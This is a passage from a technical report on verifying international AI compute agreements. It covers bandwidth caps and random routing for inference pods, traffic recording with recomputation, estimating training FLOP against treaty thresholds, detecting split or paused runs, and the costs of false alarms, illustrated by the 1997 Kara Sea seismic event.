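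## A proposal to cap traffic so that inference fits and large training does not

The classifiers described so far are meant for unrestricted networks, where an operator can run any workload. A verifier could instead restrict the network in advance, so that inference still works but a large training run becomes extremely slow. The verifier would then check equipment and byte totals instead of interpreting traffic patterns.

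### From fixed sets of chips to bandwidth limits

In 2024, Kulp and co-authors proposed manufacturing AI chips in a "Fixed Set", or pod. O'Gara and colleagues explain that each chip in a pod can connect at high speed only to the other chips in it, and that the pod's link to the outside carries very little data. The chips check their own connections and stop working if someone adds a chip or changes the firmware. However, chips in large clusters often fail, and it is unclear how an operator could securely replace one. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a regulator can change how many other chips each one may connect to.

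In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chips to the network equipment, so it could also apply to chips already in use. Each pod's outside link would have a physical switch with two settings, for example 400 gigabits per second and 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch's position.

Scher and Thiergart based the lower setting on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 GPUs, each group holding one copy of the model. Each group has to exchange about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group of the same size serving the model would receive about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than in training. They then assumed that low-communication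 training could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which reduces the training traffic to 13.1 megabytes per second. A cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold.

Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing the higher setting, perhaps once every 48 hours. That would still leave about 28,000 training steps between chances to exchange updates, compared with 500 in the two-machine test. Images and video are a harder problem, and they suggest that many pods could handle only text, with extra oversight for the rest.

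### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief, proposes allowing a thousand times more traffic than this example but also controlling where messages go. Lucid Computing develops verification products of this kind. Nobody has yet built or attacked the complete design. An AI research tool produced the appendix with most of the numbers.

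The design has four parts:

1. Each pod is one NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs, just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. The brief assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 6 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory.
2. A traffic shaper, a device that holds traffic below a set rate, limits each pod to 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute.
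3. A router sends every request to a random pod in a group of at least 100. Pods can receive data only through this router, so one pod cannot send data to another of its choice.
4. Cameras, enclosures and spot inspections make sure that the pods have no other connections, including wireless ones.

Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden wireless device running at 500 megabits per second, a speed similar to a 5G phone's, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. They suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals.

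The design is meant to stop operators from training models larger than those the pods serve. The brief's example is a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed current size.

### Deriving the cap from a fully used serving pod

Lucid Computing set the cap by estimating the traffic of a pod that serves users at full capacity. Reading one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. The 6-trillion-parameter model uses 400 billion parameters per token, so each token takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations. The brief assumes that the pod can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and achieves half of this:

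**3.6 × 10¹⁷ / (8 × 10¹¹) = 450,000 tokens read per second**

At four bytes of text per token, the pod receives 1.8 megabytes per second, or 5 to 6 with encryption and formatting. Images use more bytes per token and could raise this to 30 to 60 megabytes per second. The pod generates about 100,000 tokens per second, which adds 1 to 2 megabytes per second of outgoing text. A cap of 125 megabytes per second is about twice the highest estimate.

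Adding nacicankaya's 250-byte wrapper to each token raises the outgoing traffic to 25 megabytes per second, only a fifth of the cap. The cap therefore looks generous for a service that fits in one rack, but services that send KV caches or expert traffic between racks would exceed it.

### The penalty for training across pods

The penalty is the GPU-hours a training run needs under the restrictions divided by the GPU-hours it needs without them. It is large mainly because the 60-trillion-parameter model does not fit in one pod. Training takes more memory than serving because the chips also store gradients and the optimizer's records of earlier updates. At 8 bytes per parameter, the model and this extra data take up 480 terabytes. A rack has about 30.5 terabytes of GPU and processor memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 16 pods.

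The operator would probably divide the layers into 16 stages, one per pod. Each token would then cross 15 stage boundaries on the forward pass and 15 on the backward pass. Each crossing would transfer about 32 kilobytes, for a total of roughly 1 megabyte per token. Without restrictions, each pod would account for 12,000 tokens per second and would have to receive 11.8 gigabytes per second, which is 94 times the cap.

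The random router adds to this. Data meant for the fifth stage is useful only to the one pod in 16 that holds that stage. The other 15 deliveries use up capped bandwidth for nothing, so the penalty is 16 times higher:

**penalty = 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 1,500**

Lucid Computing then assumes that the operator can compress the data fourfold without harming the model, which lowers the penalty to about 380. The brief reports this as at least 350. If the operator uses only GPU memory, one copy of the model needs 36 pods and the penalty is about 7,800 without compression. The brief gives central estimates of 1,000 to 10,000, depending on the training method. Low-communication training helps little here because it reduces the exchange of gradients between copies of the model but not the traffic between the stages of one copy.

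The assumed computing rate is probably double what it should be. It matches the 720 petaFLOP/s (7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) that NVIDIA lists for the rack at 8-bit precision. For a newer rack with the same listed rate, NVIDIA explains that such figures are "with sparsity" unless otherwise noted. With sparsity, the chip skips half the multiplications because they involve zeros, which is not the case in ordinary training. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives a rate without sparsity of 5 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 360 for the rack. At that rate, an unrestricted pod would train half as fast as assumed, so the same cap would slow it half as much.

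The penalty also falls in proportion as the cap rises. These figures assume 16 pods per copy and fourfold compression:

| Cap per pod | Penalty at 720 petaFLOP/s | Penalty at 360 petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 380 | 190 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 38 | 19 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 4 | 2 |

A slower pod would also read fewer tokens when serving users, so the verifier could halve the cap while keeping the same margin for inference. The lower cap would restore the original penalty.

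The correction does not make a hidden run faster, because the network limits its speed. With 10,000 pods (720,000 GPUs), training the model on 40 trillion tokens would take about four years at either computing rate. Lucid Computing values the GPU time at $50 billion to $100 billion. That may be too high, since the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time while waiting for data and could serve users meanwhile, although the served model would need the GPU memory. If the training data structures had to fit in the rack's 17 terabytes of processor memory, the run would take about 13 years.

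A verifier could also record byte totals. A text service at full capacity would receive about 5% of what the cap allows, so a text-only pod that stays at the cap all day would be suspicious.

### How an operator could weaken the router

Without the router's factor of 16, the penalty would be only about 24, or 12 at the lower computing rate. An operator could come close to that lower penalty by placing all the pods that hold one stage behind the same router, because any pod chosen at random would then hold the right stage. Lucid Computing calls this the most important remaining risk and recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, an operator would need 30 to 70 hours to restore the arrangement by moving data through the capped links.

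The company is also considering letting busy pods stop receiving new requests for about ten seconds. An operator could abuse this by withdrawing every pod except the one it wants new requests to reach, so the verifier would have to limit how many can withdraw at once. Undeclared storage drives are another risk, because a pod with more memory can hold more of the model.

The penalty formula gives the stated results, but the appendix is partly out of date. It puts the largest public low-communication training runs at about 10 billion parameters, although the Covenant model has 72 billion.

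### Prototypes so far

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, another developer of verification technology, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard its success as evidence that such limits are practical. Their own two-machine system raised alerts but did not enforce a cap. Neither project tests the random router, on which most of Lucid Computing's minimum penalty depends.

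Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month test of a traffic shaper and random routing on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. A government-funded research institute will try to defeat the system, using a test plan the company does not review in advance. The partners have agreed to publish the results even if negative. The company says that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. With only two destinations, a random router picks the right one half the time, so the test cannot directly confirm a sixteenfold penalty.

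### What the operator would give up

Each pod could only answer requests. If a model needed to search the web or run code, the pod would have to send out a structured request. Software outside the pod would then carry it out and return the result as a new request, which the router would send to another random pod.

Operators would therefore lose session affinity, the practice of sending a user's next request to the machine that already stores the conversation's KV cache. Suppose an AI agent starts with a 10,000-token prompt and makes 20 tool calls, each adding 1,000 tokens. With a stored cache, the service processes 30,000 tokens in total. If every request goes to a pod without the cache, the service processes 420,000, or 14 times as many. Lucid Computing's cap allows enough traffic to resend the text, but the operator would still need more chips to reprocess it. The company also expects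 random routing to reduce performance when demand is high and says that the effect needs more research.

Loading the 6-trillion-parameter model at the capped rate would take about 13 hours, which is workable for occasional updates. According to the brief, operators could adapt text generation and classification with modest changes. Interactive debugging, direct access to stored data and experimental research code would be harder and might have to move elsewhere.

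### Smaller models, fine-tuning and science

The cap does not prevent training inside one pod. At 40% of its rate without sparsity, a pod could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in roughly nine months, and no training traffic would leave the rack. Lucid Computing also excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod from its claims.

The company says that the cap and router would still prevent such runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. This seems too strong for low-communication training. At 8 bytes per parameter, a pod has enough memory to train a model of up to 3.8 trillion parameters. If every pod holds a complete copy, all the copies need the same averaged update, so it hardly matters which pod the router picks. The operator can encode the update so that a pod can rebuild it from any sufficiently large set of pieces. Scher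 and Thiergart estimate that low-communication training of Llama 3.1 405B would use 13.1 megabytes per second, about a tenth of the cap. Faster chips would raise the traffic, but probably not tenfold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, a tenth of the cap. Each site had computing power equal to at most 16 H100 GPUs, much less than one of these pods. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, training across sites cost about three times as much as training in one cluster. Because the small sites also limited the model's size, the run trained a 160-billion-parameter model on seven times the ideal amount of data, and the result was only as good as a well-proportioned run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Both penalties are far below a factor of 350.

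*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such progress in distributed training will quickly make fixed sets less effective. The argument is strongest for models that fit in one pod. For larger models, an operator would also need to shrink the traffic between stages. Lucid Computing notes that nobody has shown strong compression of that traffic when training a frontier model from scratch.

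Large scientific simulations would not work in these pods. By the rough method used earlier for ICON, a pod of 72 GPUs would exchange about 45 megabytes per second with its neighbors for each physical quantity, so three quantities would exceed the cap. The router would also send at least 99% of the border data to the wrong pod. An operator would have to run such simulations on unrestricted machines, where the verifier would again need a classifier to distinguish them from training. O'Gara and colleagues list avoiding harm to non-AI work as an open research question for such limits.

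### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

The main alternative leaves traffic unrestricted but keeps evidence of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on the data center's external links. The gateway computes a hash of every message, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the message. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the messages. Later, the verifier selects some of the messages, and a separate secure cluster runs the declared model on the recorded requests to check that it produces the recorded answers.

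Checking a random sample of answers can be enough to detect an undeclared model. If the model produced 1% of the answers, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one of its answers with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This method could detect the use of a secretly trained model of any size. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that external records do not directly reveal the training itself. But the operator would risk a mismatch by using the new model to answer requests, and would leave a record by sending out its weights. Recording internal traffic as well could reveal some of the hidden computation.

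Lucid Computing concedes that recomputation can give stronger guarantees, especially for smaller models and new training methods, and presents its own design as a first phase. It argues for starting with a cap because recomputation is harder to deploy. GPUs do not always produce the same output from the same input, so developers might have to redesign their software. The secure cluster would also need model weights and users' data, and both sides would have to trust it to protect them. A cap requires only standard network equipment and a count of bytes.

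Supporters of recording answer some of these objections. nacicankaya estimates that taps on external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, and taps on internal links about 0.2% to 1.5%. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, optical splitters let the operator see everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the two sides do not have to trust the same processor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that sampling keeps the extra work small and that the same records could show whether an operator runs only approved models. These answers do not solve exact replay, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to other research.

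Recomputation is also far from ready. According to an Amodo status report that Lucid Computing cites, work on secure recomputation servers, tap installation, and physical security is not on track, and adversarial testing of recomputation has not started. A cap needs physical security just as much, however, because a hidden cable would defeat either system.

A verifier could also use both the cap and later checks. The cap would limit each pod to about 11 terabytes of traffic per day in each direction, which would limit how much the operator has to store for those checks.

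## Telling small permitted jobs from runs above a treaty threshold

A cap on traffic between pods cannot stop a training run that fits inside one pod. Whether such a run breaks an agreement may depend on its total computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that works this way. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI that far surpasses humans. Their draft counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and sets thresholds at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴:

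| Operations in the run | Pretraining a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the draft as an example.

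The numbers are best guesses, and a technical body could change them or grant exceptions, such as for medical technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports other proposals with limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had already exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. A prohibited run could therefore be much smaller than a frontier run, so a verifier could not find it just by looking for tens of thousands of connected chips.

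### Why recognizing training is not enough

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run passes 10²² operations after about 7 hours, 10²³ after 2.9 days and 10²⁴ after 29 days. The traffic looks the same throughout because the chips exchange gradients in the same way at every step. Even a perfect classifier would label both a 20-day run and a 40-day run as training, although only the longer one exceeds a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

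The limit also depends on where the model came from. A run of 5 × 10²³ operations is allowed, with approval, if it pretrains a new model, but not if it continues training an existing one. Both runs can use the same software and produce the same flow matrix.

Some prohibited runs might not look like one job. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches in which developers train a model many times with different settings. These attempts need not exchange data, so in flow records they could look like a hundred small, unrelated jobs.

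### Estimating total operations

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that rate that a job actually achieves. Multiplying the two gives one chip's useful rate, and multiplying by the number of chips and the duration in seconds gives the total:

**total operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × duration**

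Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. *Thomson* (2026) applies the European Union's version of the formula to a real model, using the developer's own records. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical check on such reports.

Network data can supply two of the four factors. The job boundary gives the number of chips, and the first and last training bursts give the duration. The peak rate depends on the type of chip, which a verifier can look up after an inspection.

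Utilization is harder to determine. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for training Llama 3.1 on H100s. The Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 250,000 hours of A100 time for 5.7 × 10²² operations, or 20% of peak. Utilization was only about 8% in its post-training (the stages after pretraining), because generating text and waiting for other chips left much of the hardware unused. *Thomson* estimates 4.6 × 10²³ operations for about 88,000 hours of B200 time, or 65% of peak. At 30% utilization, the same chip-hours would give only 2.1 × 10²³ operations.

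Not knowing the number format widens the range further. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, and an H100 can perform about twice as many of them per second as 16-bit operations. Flow records do not directly show which format the chips calculate in.

Traffic may still offer some indirect evidence through another common estimate:

**total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The size of the gradient exchange roughly indicates the number of parameters. Pipeline traffic can indicate the number of tokens, because each token adds an activation of fixed size. In a model with 4,096 two-byte numbers per activation, a token adds 8,192 bytes, so 34 gigabytes sent forward between two stages in one step would mean about 4.2 million tokens.

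However, the verifier would have to guess the size of an activation, and the operator could compress the activations. Mixture-of-experts models cause a larger error, because the formula should count only the parameters each token uses, but the gradients cover all of them. For the model in Lucid Computing's design, which has 6 trillion parameters and uses 400 billion of them for each token, the estimate would be 15 times too high.

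Access to the chips would help more. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates utilization from a GPU's clock speed and a single counter that records how busy its matrix-calculation units are. A verifier would need some protection against false readings from this counter, as with other chip counters.

### A thousand chips and a single rack

Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same figure that *BYOD* (2026) uses to convert training operations into GPU-hours. The 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations in the example are therefore about 40% of peak, in line with Llama 3.1. A thousand such chips reach the ban in about a month:

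**10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days**

Now take one rack with 72 newer GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second:

**10²⁴ / (72 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 13.9 million seconds ≈ 161 days**

The figures in *Thomson* imply that a B200 peaks at about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the assumed rate is about 45% of peak. The rack could be faster with 8-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis gives an 8-bit rate without sparsity for such a rack, and at 40% of that rate the run would take about 80 days.

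Memory would not prevent this. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, and the rack has enough memory to train a much larger model.

The gradients could stay on the rack's internal links, so a verifier who relied on the switches above the rack couldn't tell how many chips the job used or how long it ran. The draft partly covers this case by requiring operators to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues list this type of rack, the GB200 NVL72, as an example of such a cluster. By the peak rate above, it is equivalent to about 160 H100s.

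Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip used above, the two times would be 18 days and about five years.

### How small errors move a job across the line

Suppose a verifier estimates that a job used 1,000 H100s for 25 days. A fairly small error in any factor can change the verdict:

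| | Chips | Days | Useful operations per chip per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's estimate | 1,000 | 25 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| 200 chips missed | 1,200 | 25 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 days missed | 1,000 | 30 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips faster than assumed | 1,000 | 25 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁴ |

Errors in the same direction compound. If the verifier underestimates the number of chips, the duration and the useful rate by 10% each, the estimate of total computation is 27% too low, and a run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations appears to stay within the limit. The error is larger if the verifier cannot tell from the records that two halves belong to the same run, because each half then appears to be a separate run that used only 50% of the computation.

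Reporting a range would be more honest. At full 8-bit speed, 1,000 H100s would need almost 6 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the verifier can clear any shorter run on that number of chips. At 20% of the 16-bit peak, the same chips would need 59 days. For a run of between 6 and 59 days, chip count and duration alone cannot show whether it reached 10²⁴ operations.

Most jobs would probably fall outside such a range. The jobs that LLMPrism found averaged at most about 152 GPUs. If those were H100s at the usual rate, an average job would have to run for about 190 days to reach the ban's threshold. But it would pass 10²² operations in about two days, so many ordinary jobs might need approval. A verifier could reserve closer inspection for jobs near a limit, since wrongly accusing an operator also does harm.

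### Runs that stop and start again

Chip-days, the number of active chips each day summed over the run, are a better measure of duration than calendar time. With calendar time, a week-long pause makes a run look too large, but if the verifier treats the restart as a new job, the count goes back to zero. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per H100, 10²⁴ operations take about 28,900 H100-days.

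Suppose a run uses 1,000 H100s for 15 days, pauses for three days, and continues on 800 other H100s for 20 days. The two parts total 31,000 chip-days, or about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but each part alone stays below 6 × 10²³.

The two parts share no machines, so the verifier needs other evidence to link them. The sizes of the gradient transfers might match, although they can change when engineers divide the model differently across 800 chips. The size of a full checkpoint should change less, because it depends mainly on the number of parameters.

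Matching checkpoint sizes don't prove that two jobs are linked, because two customers who fine-tune the same public model would save checkpoints of the same size. The verifier would have more reason to link the jobs if the new machines loaded their checkpoint from the storage location where the old ones had saved theirs.

### Work divided among customers or providers

Banks use the term "structuring" for splitting a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, apply the idea to training runs that a developer splits among accounts or cloud providers. The parts may run one after another, each continuing from the last one's weights, or run in parallel and exchange updates. Their proposed method has four steps:

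1. Each provider marks a job as possible training if its total operations, speed or bandwidth between machines exceeds a low threshold.
2. Providers report these jobs to each other or to a central body, using an identifier for each customer.
3. The recipient adds up a customer's successive jobs, and any parallel jobs that exchange enough data.
4. It requests an inspection if the combined operations or speed exceeds a limit.

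The method is designed to avoid missing violations, even if that means more false alarms. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add activity to disguise a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. They support this by reasoning about possible evasions, not with measured detection or false-alarm rates.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* warns that the scheme depends on each provider correctly classifying the jobs on its own chips. The low thresholds reduce this dependence, because a large job counts as possible training whatever it looks like. But large inference services count too, so providers would still need a good classifier to avoid inspecting many permitted ones.

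Lowering the treaty limit makes this problem worse. Seferis and Fist were considering a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and proposed a speed limit low enough that a run would take at least three or four years to reach it. For a three-year run, that speed limit equals about 2,600 H100s at the usual rate. With a treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations, it would equal only 26 H100s, so any customer steadily using a few H100 servers could trigger an inspection.

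Their assumption that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the relevant runs would also fail, since one rack is enough to reach 10²⁴. Ansari notes that cloud providers' records do not cover privately owned machines and are not automatically combined across providers. The method also depends on providers knowing who their customers are. A developer could evade the method by acting through several companies, unless investigators found the common owner.

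Splitting a run would still take considerable effort under the draft, because its lowest threshold is far below the ban. A developer would need more than 100 parts to keep each one below 10²² operations, and each part would have to finish in less than 7 hours on 1,000 H100s. The same chips would load and save similar checkpoints several times a day for a month. This pattern would be conspicuous in storage records even if every part were under a different customer's name.

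Parts of a run that train in parallel are harder to link if they use low-communication training. Seferis and Fist identify training with almost no exchange of data as the case their method cannot catch. They doubted that such training would scale, citing tests on models of up to a billion parameters. But the later Covenant run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens), almost half the draft's limit for new models.

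The draft would cover most of that run's participants individually, because eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s. But 64 sites with 16 H100s each would all be exempt on size alone, and together they would have slightly more computing power than the thousand-chip cluster. The draft treats machines as one cluster if the bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, over 200 times the Covenant participants' upload speed. It also counts machines "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, whatever their bandwidth. That would cover the 64 sites, but a verifier would first have to find the connection between them.

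### Declarations, chip registers and storage records

The draft requires the operator of any run above 10²² operations to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of total operations before starting. Inspectors can then check the estimate against the network records. Suppose an operator declares that it will train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.6 × 10²² operations. At the usual rate, that would take about 2,800 H100-days. If flow records show 1,000 H100s training for 10 days, either the chips achieved only 11% of their peak or they did more work than the operator declared. Such low utilization would be plausible for post-training but suspicious for ordinary pretraining. Rerunning part of the declared work could show which explanation is right.

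A chip register gives the peak rate and an upper limit on the chip count. Under the draft, it would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available. Operators would update it at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. The verifier would then know about racks whose internal traffic no switch records, and could notice if chips moved between sites during a run.

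Storage records can help show how long a run lasted and whether it started from an existing model. Regular checkpoints would show that training inside a rack was continuing, unless the operator kept them on drives in the rack. A large read from storage at the start would suggest that the job continued from an existing model, which matters because further training has a lower limit. A restarted run usually also loads the optimizer's records of earlier updates. For a 70-billion-parameter model, those records would take 560 gigabytes at 8 bytes per parameter, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights at 2 bytes each. An operator could discard the optimizer's records to make a restart look like a different kind of job, though this would probably set training back somewhat.

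With a complete register, the verifier could also subtract the work it can account for from the total capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators record what their chips do and that verifiers check these records, partly by rerunning some of the work, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A data center with 1,000 H100s has 90,000 chip-days in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs 28,900 of them at the usual rate. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for at least 68% of the chips' time, or about 94% if the run could use full 8-bit speed.

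In a data center with 100,000 H100s, the same prohibited run would use only about 0.3% of the chips' time over 90 days. The verifier would have to account for 99.7% of the chips' time if the run went at the usual rate, or more than 99.9% if it went as fast as possible.

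## What a false alarm costs, from the 1997 Kara Sea event to a data center

A verifier who investigates unexplained jobs will sometimes suspect an innocent operator. Governments have made this kind of mistake when monitoring nuclear tests. On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe and Russia recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. US officials suspected a secret test and complained to Moscow. The tremor was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometers from the site, but the US took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

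### How the accusation arose

Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reported that the CIA was already suspicious before the tremor. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground on Novaya Zemlya, and one analyst thought the activity looked exactly like preparations for past tests. The tremor also came close to 5 a.m. local time, and earlier Russian tests had likewise taken place close to the hour.

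About ten government specialists met to examine the data. They discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden because the sensors were not properly calibrated, and concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert to policymakers left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an earlier nuclear test.

| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
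| 16 August | Within about an hour, computers at the treaty's prototype data center place the event at sea |
| 18 August | The CIA alert reports a probable nuclear test on the island |
| 21 August | Norwegian scientists tell the Pentagon that the event was offshore |
| Late August | US officials publicly describe an event with "explosive characteristics" |
| Early September | The specialists accept that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity on the island |
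| 17 October | A White House official still calls it more likely than not an explosion |
| 4 November | The CIA states that it was almost certainly not nuclear |

Some Pentagon officials had gone further than the public statement. According to a newspaper report cited by the Arms Control Association, they had "high confidence" that there had been a nuclear test with a yield of 100 to 1,000 tons of TNT.

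### The evidence for an earthquake

Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, explained why the location alone almost ruled out a nuclear test. The sea there is about 400 meters deep, so a test would have required a vast drilling operation, and nobody had seen one.

The seismic waves also showed that the event was about 80 kilometers farther from a station in northern Finland than the test site was. P waves, which compress the rock, arrive before S waves, which shake it sideways, and the delay between them grows by roughly one second for every 10 kilometers they travel. At the Finnish station, the delay was about eight seconds longer than for Russia's last nuclear test in 1990. The event's P waves were also weak compared with its S waves, as is typical of earthquakes, and an aftershock followed about four hours later.

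The nearest station of the treaty's network was out of service that day, and the Finnish station was not part of the network. Ringdal (1997), at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, could not determine the source's depth from the available data. Schweitzer and Kennett (2007), in *Comparison of Location Procedures*, reanalyzed the records from all available stations and concluded that the source was most likely an earthquake 10 to 30 kilometers down, too deep for anyone to have placed a bomb.

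The official retraction was more cautious. The CIA (1997) said that experts could not be certain from the seismic data whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. It also said that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on the island in mid-August, but that these were almost certainly unconnected with the tremor. The analysts had treated two unrelated events as confirming each other. A verifier could make the same mistake if an operator received new chips in the same week that an ordinary service began producing unusual traffic.

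### What the episode cost

Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. The US government had to search its intelligence for supporting evidence, and the CIA director appointed four outside experts to review the case.

The effect on the treaty is harder to measure. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate for approval on 23 September, while officials still described the event as unresolved. Richards and Kim thought the event showed that the monitoring worked well, but opponents used it to argue that nobody could verify the treaty. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, the seismologist Lynn Sykes expected the event to play a key role in the debate.

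The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but there is no good evidence that the false alarm caused this. Senators had a more recent reason for doubt in the week of the debate, when the Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA* relayed a report that the CIA could not monitor very small Russian tests accurately enough to ensure compliance.

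### How test-ban monitors screen earthquakes

The treaty's designers planned 321 monitoring stations, 170 of them seismic. Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, describe how its data center screens out events that look natural. More than 20,000 earthquakes a year have a magnitude of at least 3.5, so much of the screening has to be automatic. The experimental procedure uses four kinds of evidence:

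- depth, because nobody can place a bomb more than about 10 kilometers down;
- location, because an underwater explosion would also produce a distinctive sound in the sea;
- the strength of waves through the Earth compared with waves along its surface, which are usually weaker for explosions;
- the strength of P waves compared with S waves.

None of these tests is enough alone. The depth test, for example, screens out only about 15% of events, because depth estimates are often too uncertain. Telling a nuclear explosion from a chemical one requires radioactive traces or an inspection, because seismic waves cannot show the difference. The data center passes on its results, and each government makes its own judgment.

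Bowers and Selby warn that past explosions are a poor sample for setting the criteria. Most took place at a few test sites, and the countries responsible usually made little effort to hide the seismic waves. One alternative is to learn what ordinary earthquakes look like and investigate any event that differs. Kimpson's method takes a similar approach, comparing a chip's power with recordings of its declared work.

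Violations are rare in this field, too. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (Fisk, Bottone and colleagues, 2000) tested screening on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997. Two were nuclear tests, or about one in 15,000. A screening method with a 3% false-alarm rate would have raised about 900 false alarms in those two years, more than one a day.

Seismologists now do much better than that. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimates that fewer than about one event a year remains hard to identify, which is few enough to inspect on site. Compared with 20,000 earthquakes a year, that is about 50 in a million. But the figure comes from studying individual events in detail, often with data from outside the treaty's network, so it is not the error rate of an automatic classifier.

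### False-alarm probabilities in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors of civilian nuclear plants choose a false-alarm probability before testing. They compare the amount of uranium or plutonium that should be in a plant with the amount they measure. Measurements are never exact, so material can seem to be missing when nobody has taken any. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability and explains that a low value limits how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate.

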